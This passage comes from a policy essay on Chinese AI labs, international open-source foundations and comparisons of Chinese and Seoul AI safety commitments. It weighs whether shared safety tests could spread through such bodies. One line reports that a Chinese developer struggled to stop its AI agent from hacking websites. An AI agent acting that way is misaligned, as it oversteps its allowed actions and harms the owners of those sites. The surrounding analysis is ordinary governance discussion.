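Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the American non-profit Ai2, was on the same trip. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, Lambert reports that far fewer researchers in China than in the United States had developed opinions about AI's long-term social risks. Questions about how models should behave often confused the Chinese researchers. Lambert writes warmly about them but openly wants American labs to lead in open models.

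Lambert first attributed the researchers' reluctance to humility, but in a correction on 7 May attributed it to their having grown up in a system that discourages debate about how society should change. If so, their silence in front of foreign guests is poor evidence that they have no concerns. A reader who claimed to work at one of the labs commented that wider social and moral perspectives are "often overwhelmed by a pure engineering mindset and also by power". The reader's claim is unverified, but the comment suggests that some employees have views they don't share with visitors.

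Kevin Xu, another member of the group, writes in Interconnected's *ChinAI Mood* (2026) that researchers told the visitors AI should be safe but thought their government should work out how. An engineer who takes that view might happily write code with an American company and still think safety rules are the government's job.

The most sceptical account is Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, whose author was then at the China Media Project and about to join the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. It warns that everyone the author met was trying to make a good impression. White writes that open source is "in the DNA" of Chinese labs. The Lingua Sinica author heard a non-technical employee use the same phrase and thought it echoed the government's official position.

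Lingua Sinica also has the most detail on safety. Technicians at Moonshot called AI safety research "overrated" and saw little need to study superintelligence when they had so little computing power. At another company, a developer's main difficulty was stopping its agent from hacking websites. The developer's team had built its own safety framework, based partly on the work of METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

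The four accounts agree on a lot, but the writers travelled together and often met the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had travelled separately. The accounts may also be out of date. Headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* from September and October 2026 refer to a new safety department at ByteDance, a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and limits on the ability of Moonshot's Kimi to help with cyberattacks.

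### Why companies say they take part

Companies give different reasons for joining a foundation and for publishing models, and a foundation helps with some of these goals more than others. The last column of the table is a judgement.

| Motive | Who gives it | How much a foundation helps |
|---|---|---|
| Making chips work with PyTorch | Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba Cloud | A lot, through regular meetings with maintainers and other chip companies |
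| Making AI cheaper and easier to build | Ant Group | Somewhat, because members share the cost of common software |
| Reputation and foreign customers | Moonshot researchers and others | Somewhat, through conferences and publicity |
| Recruitment | Several AI labs | A little; publishing a good model probably does more |
| Feedback on models | Several AI labs | A little; anyone can test a published model |

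Huawei's Fred Li told the Linux Foundation in September 2026 that the company's goal since joining had been to "make diverse computing power ubiquitous". Ant's chief technology officer, Zhengyu He, wanted more people to be able to build with AI and afford to use it. Neither they nor the executives from Alibaba Cloud and Cambricon mentioned safety, although Ant's talk on secure agents touched on it.

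Accounts of the other motives come mostly from conversations with the labs. White found that the labs use open source to recruit staff and build credibility, and a Moonshot researcher told Lingua Sinica that without it "no-one knows who we are". Lambert heard that outside developers' feedback helps companies improve a general model, which they can then adapt privately for their own products.

These reasons may not keep the best models open. According to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, Moonshot's researchers favoured open source while its marketing team wanted the higher revenue from closed models. Xu found that some labs see no point in releasing a model with more than a trillion parameters, because few people can run one on their own machine. If labs keep their largest models closed, a foundation's tests might cover only the weaker ones.

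Companies do talk about safety in other settings. ZTE's web page *AI for All Safely, Securely and Trustworthy* promises risk-based controls and a single governance framework. In May 2026 the World Internet Conference (2026) reported on AI principles involving Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek. The principles include "controllability", which the Trusted AI Committee had left out of its list.

### The promises the same companies made in China

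The most useful Chinese text for comparison is the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) of the China AI Industry Alliance, an industry group guided by China's industry ministry, MIIT. The first 17 signatories included Huawei, Alibaba, Ant, Baidu, Tencent and 4Paradigm. These six have each belonged to at least one of the Linux Foundation's AI bodies or provided an officer to one. ZTE and four other companies signed in 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Lenovo, Cambricon and Moonshot are not among these 22 signatories.

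The companies promised to:

- name a leader and a specialist team for AI safety;
- have experts try to make each model misbehave before releasing or updating it;
- protect training data and users' private information;
- monitor their infrastructure and prepare for security incidents;
- tell the public about a model's abilities, limits and risks;
- study newer risks, such as those from agents, and share the findings.

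They also promised "appropriate safety measures" for open-source releases, without defining the term. The July 2025 version, which Secrss reproduced in Chinese and English, adds a promise to exchange methods with other countries for identifying and reducing risks. A company could keep that promise through a foundation, although the text doesn't mention foundations.

*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares the original text with the commitments that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others made at the 2024 Seoul summit. Both include adversarial testing, transparency and internal safety structures, sometimes in identical language. The biggest difference is that the Seoul companies also promised to set limits on risk in advance and decide what to do if a model crossed them. Singer organises unofficial talks between American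 and Chinese experts and so has some interest in finding common ground, but anyone can check the comparison against the published texts.

A common basis therefore exists on paper. The next table compares the Chinese commitments with the foundations' own texts.

| Subject | Chinese commitments | Foundation texts | Scope for a shared norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Adversarial tests for new and updated models | The Model Openness Framework requires test results, but not on safety | Good, if companies agree on a few tests |
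| Public information | Abilities, limits and risks | Several texts recommend similar disclosures | Good; a common form would be enough |
| Responsibility | A named leader and team | The Responsible Generative AI Framework suggests putting someone in charge | Fair, but hard to check from outside |
| Open releases | "Appropriate" safety measures | The OpenMDW licence has no safety conditions | Poor until someone defines "appropriate" |
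| Halting a risky release | No fixed limit | No fixed limit | Poor |

Testing is the best place to start. Alibaba could run an agreed safety test on a new Qwen model and publish the score with the other results that the Model Openness Framework requires. The same document would help it keep its Chinese promise and meet the foundation's requirement. IBM could do the same for one of its models without signing a Chinese commitment.

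Companies have been slower to provide evidence of following the commitments than to sign them. According to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), 18 companies disclosed in July 2025 how they were carrying out the commitments. CAICT, the MIIT think tank that drafted the commitments, presents these disclosures as responsible practice. Concordia AI found the 43 published summaries too generic to reveal much about any one company's work.

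Western companies have also fallen short of the Seoul commitments. In AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Elmgren, Singer and Guest describe compliance as patchy worldwide and say that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments.

CAICT also tests models, with help from alliance members. Its tests identified high risks, but most of the reported results don't name the model, according to Jeff Ding's newsletter ChinAI. Without names, customers can't tell which models to avoid, and rivals can't repeat the tests. Publishing named results in a common format would be a real improvement, and it wouldn't require companies to agree on any more principles.

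Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* suggests that cooperation against cyber, biological and chemical misuse is more viable than proposals about losing control of AI. This fits White's account of the labs' existing work. Detailed test questions about making a biological weapon would have to stay private, but a government testing body could keep them while companies published the scores and a general description of the test.

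### Can contact and shared tools help?

White and Xu both value contact. White writes that there is effectively no "US vs. China" at the engineering level, because researchers have friends at foreign labs and contribute to the same code. Xu saw friendships and mutual respect form during the trip. Such relationships could help with safety, since an engineer who finds a dangerous fault is more likely to warn someone they know.

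Trust between two engineers doesn't give either of them permission to share an unpublished result. Much of the contact that White and Xu describe took place over meals or on X and Hugging Face, so it didn't depend on a foundation. A foundation can add years of regular meetings about the same piece of work. Huawei and Intel engineers already have this through PyTorch, though they meet to discuss chips.

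CAICT supports a different argument, that norms can spread through shared tools. It says that by adopting MCP, American and Chinese companies are gradually giving the industry a safe and standard way to connect AI systems to other software. CAICT has an interest in showing Chinese industry as responsible, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent helped with its report. Still, a Chinese institution is crediting an American company's invention with making AI safer.

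Elmgren, Singer and Guest note that Shanghai AI Lab used Inspect, the British government's testing software, to evaluate models for severe risks. They see this as part of an "organic diffusion of best practices" that can continue without a global agreement.

Safety tools have spread without help from the foundations. Inspect came from a government and METR's methods from a non-profit, while Chinese companies began using MCP before it had a foundation. Developers also adopt most tools because they are useful. Many Chinese labs copied GRPO, a training method from DeepSeek, because it made their models reason better, but a safety test that delays a launch offers no similar benefit.

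A foundation could make up for this by building the test into software that developers already use. If vLLM ran a short safety check whenever someone added support for a new model, developers would see the result with almost no extra effort, even if they then ignored a bad score. This is an inference from how other tools spread, and no published author appears to have proposed it for the foundations.

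CAICT also says the usual safeguards are hard to apply to open-source models. A built-in test would have the same weakness, because a malicious user could remove it.

### Advantage, control and authority

Some critics think Chinese openness is mainly a way to gain advantage. An anonymous source told The Beijing News that the visit by White and the others was a good chance to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas. According to Lingua Sinica, the source hoped that companies such as Apple and Walmart would adopt the models.

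Other writers see benefits for the Chinese state. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* argues that open models carry Chinese technical standards to developing countries. In Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, Graham Webster makes the milder point that people who build on Chinese technology may come to see China more favourably. Both pieces are about models, so applying their arguments to foundation seats is an inference.

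The best reply is that Western members want advantages too, and that self-interest often makes cooperation last. Self-interest becomes a problem only when following a safety rule would cost a company money, and an American company would face the same temptation to break it.

It is harder to judge how far the Chinese state directs the labs. White says the government has not picked winners, and Lambert saw no sign of top officials influencing technical decisions, though a foreign visitor would be unlikely to hear about such influence. Lab leaders told the Asia Society that they felt no pressure to close their models, even as public reports indicated that Beijing was considering export restrictions. The leaders may have been discreet or unaware of any such plans.

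A more serious objection is that companies make the important safety decisions inside their labs. Lingua Sinica found that developers had worked for months on the dangers of agents before the regulator issued its guidance. Lingua Sinica doesn't discuss foundations, but the same reasoning applies to them. A committee at LF AI & Data can't decide whether Moonshot delays a model or removes a dangerous ability from it.

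Even so, labs do use outside work, as the team that drew on METR's work shows. Competition might also make a common test more attractive than a private one. If only Alibaba delays a launch by two weeks for testing, it falls behind ByteDance, but if both run the same test, neither gains an advantage. This too is an inference, and it holds only if most leading labs take part.

Again, no one appears to have argued in print that a low profile means low authority, but there is some evidence for it. Singer notes that recommendations by the AI Industry Alliance's working groups in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. China's main AI standards body now has its own safety working group, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. No text from LF AI & Data is known to have had a comparable effect on Chinese law.

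Companies can also work with foreign organizations in these official settings. City News Service's *Open-source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business* (2025) reports that CAICT launched an initiative on the safety of open-source models with Ant, the British Standards Institution and a United Nations agency. Ant joined the PyTorch Foundation more than a year later. A company that wants its safety work to impress Chinese regulators has good reason to choose CAICT's initiative.

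Official backing doesn't guarantee that much work gets done. Elmgren, Singer and Guest found that the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, had government support but no dedicated staff or budget. A technical practice can also spread without legal authority, as PyTorch's interface for outside chips has. The foundations could develop and maintain a test, and Chinese and Western standards bodies could then decide whether to require it. For this to work, Chinese members would need to send people who test models, but so far their most active representatives have been chip engineers and open-source managers.
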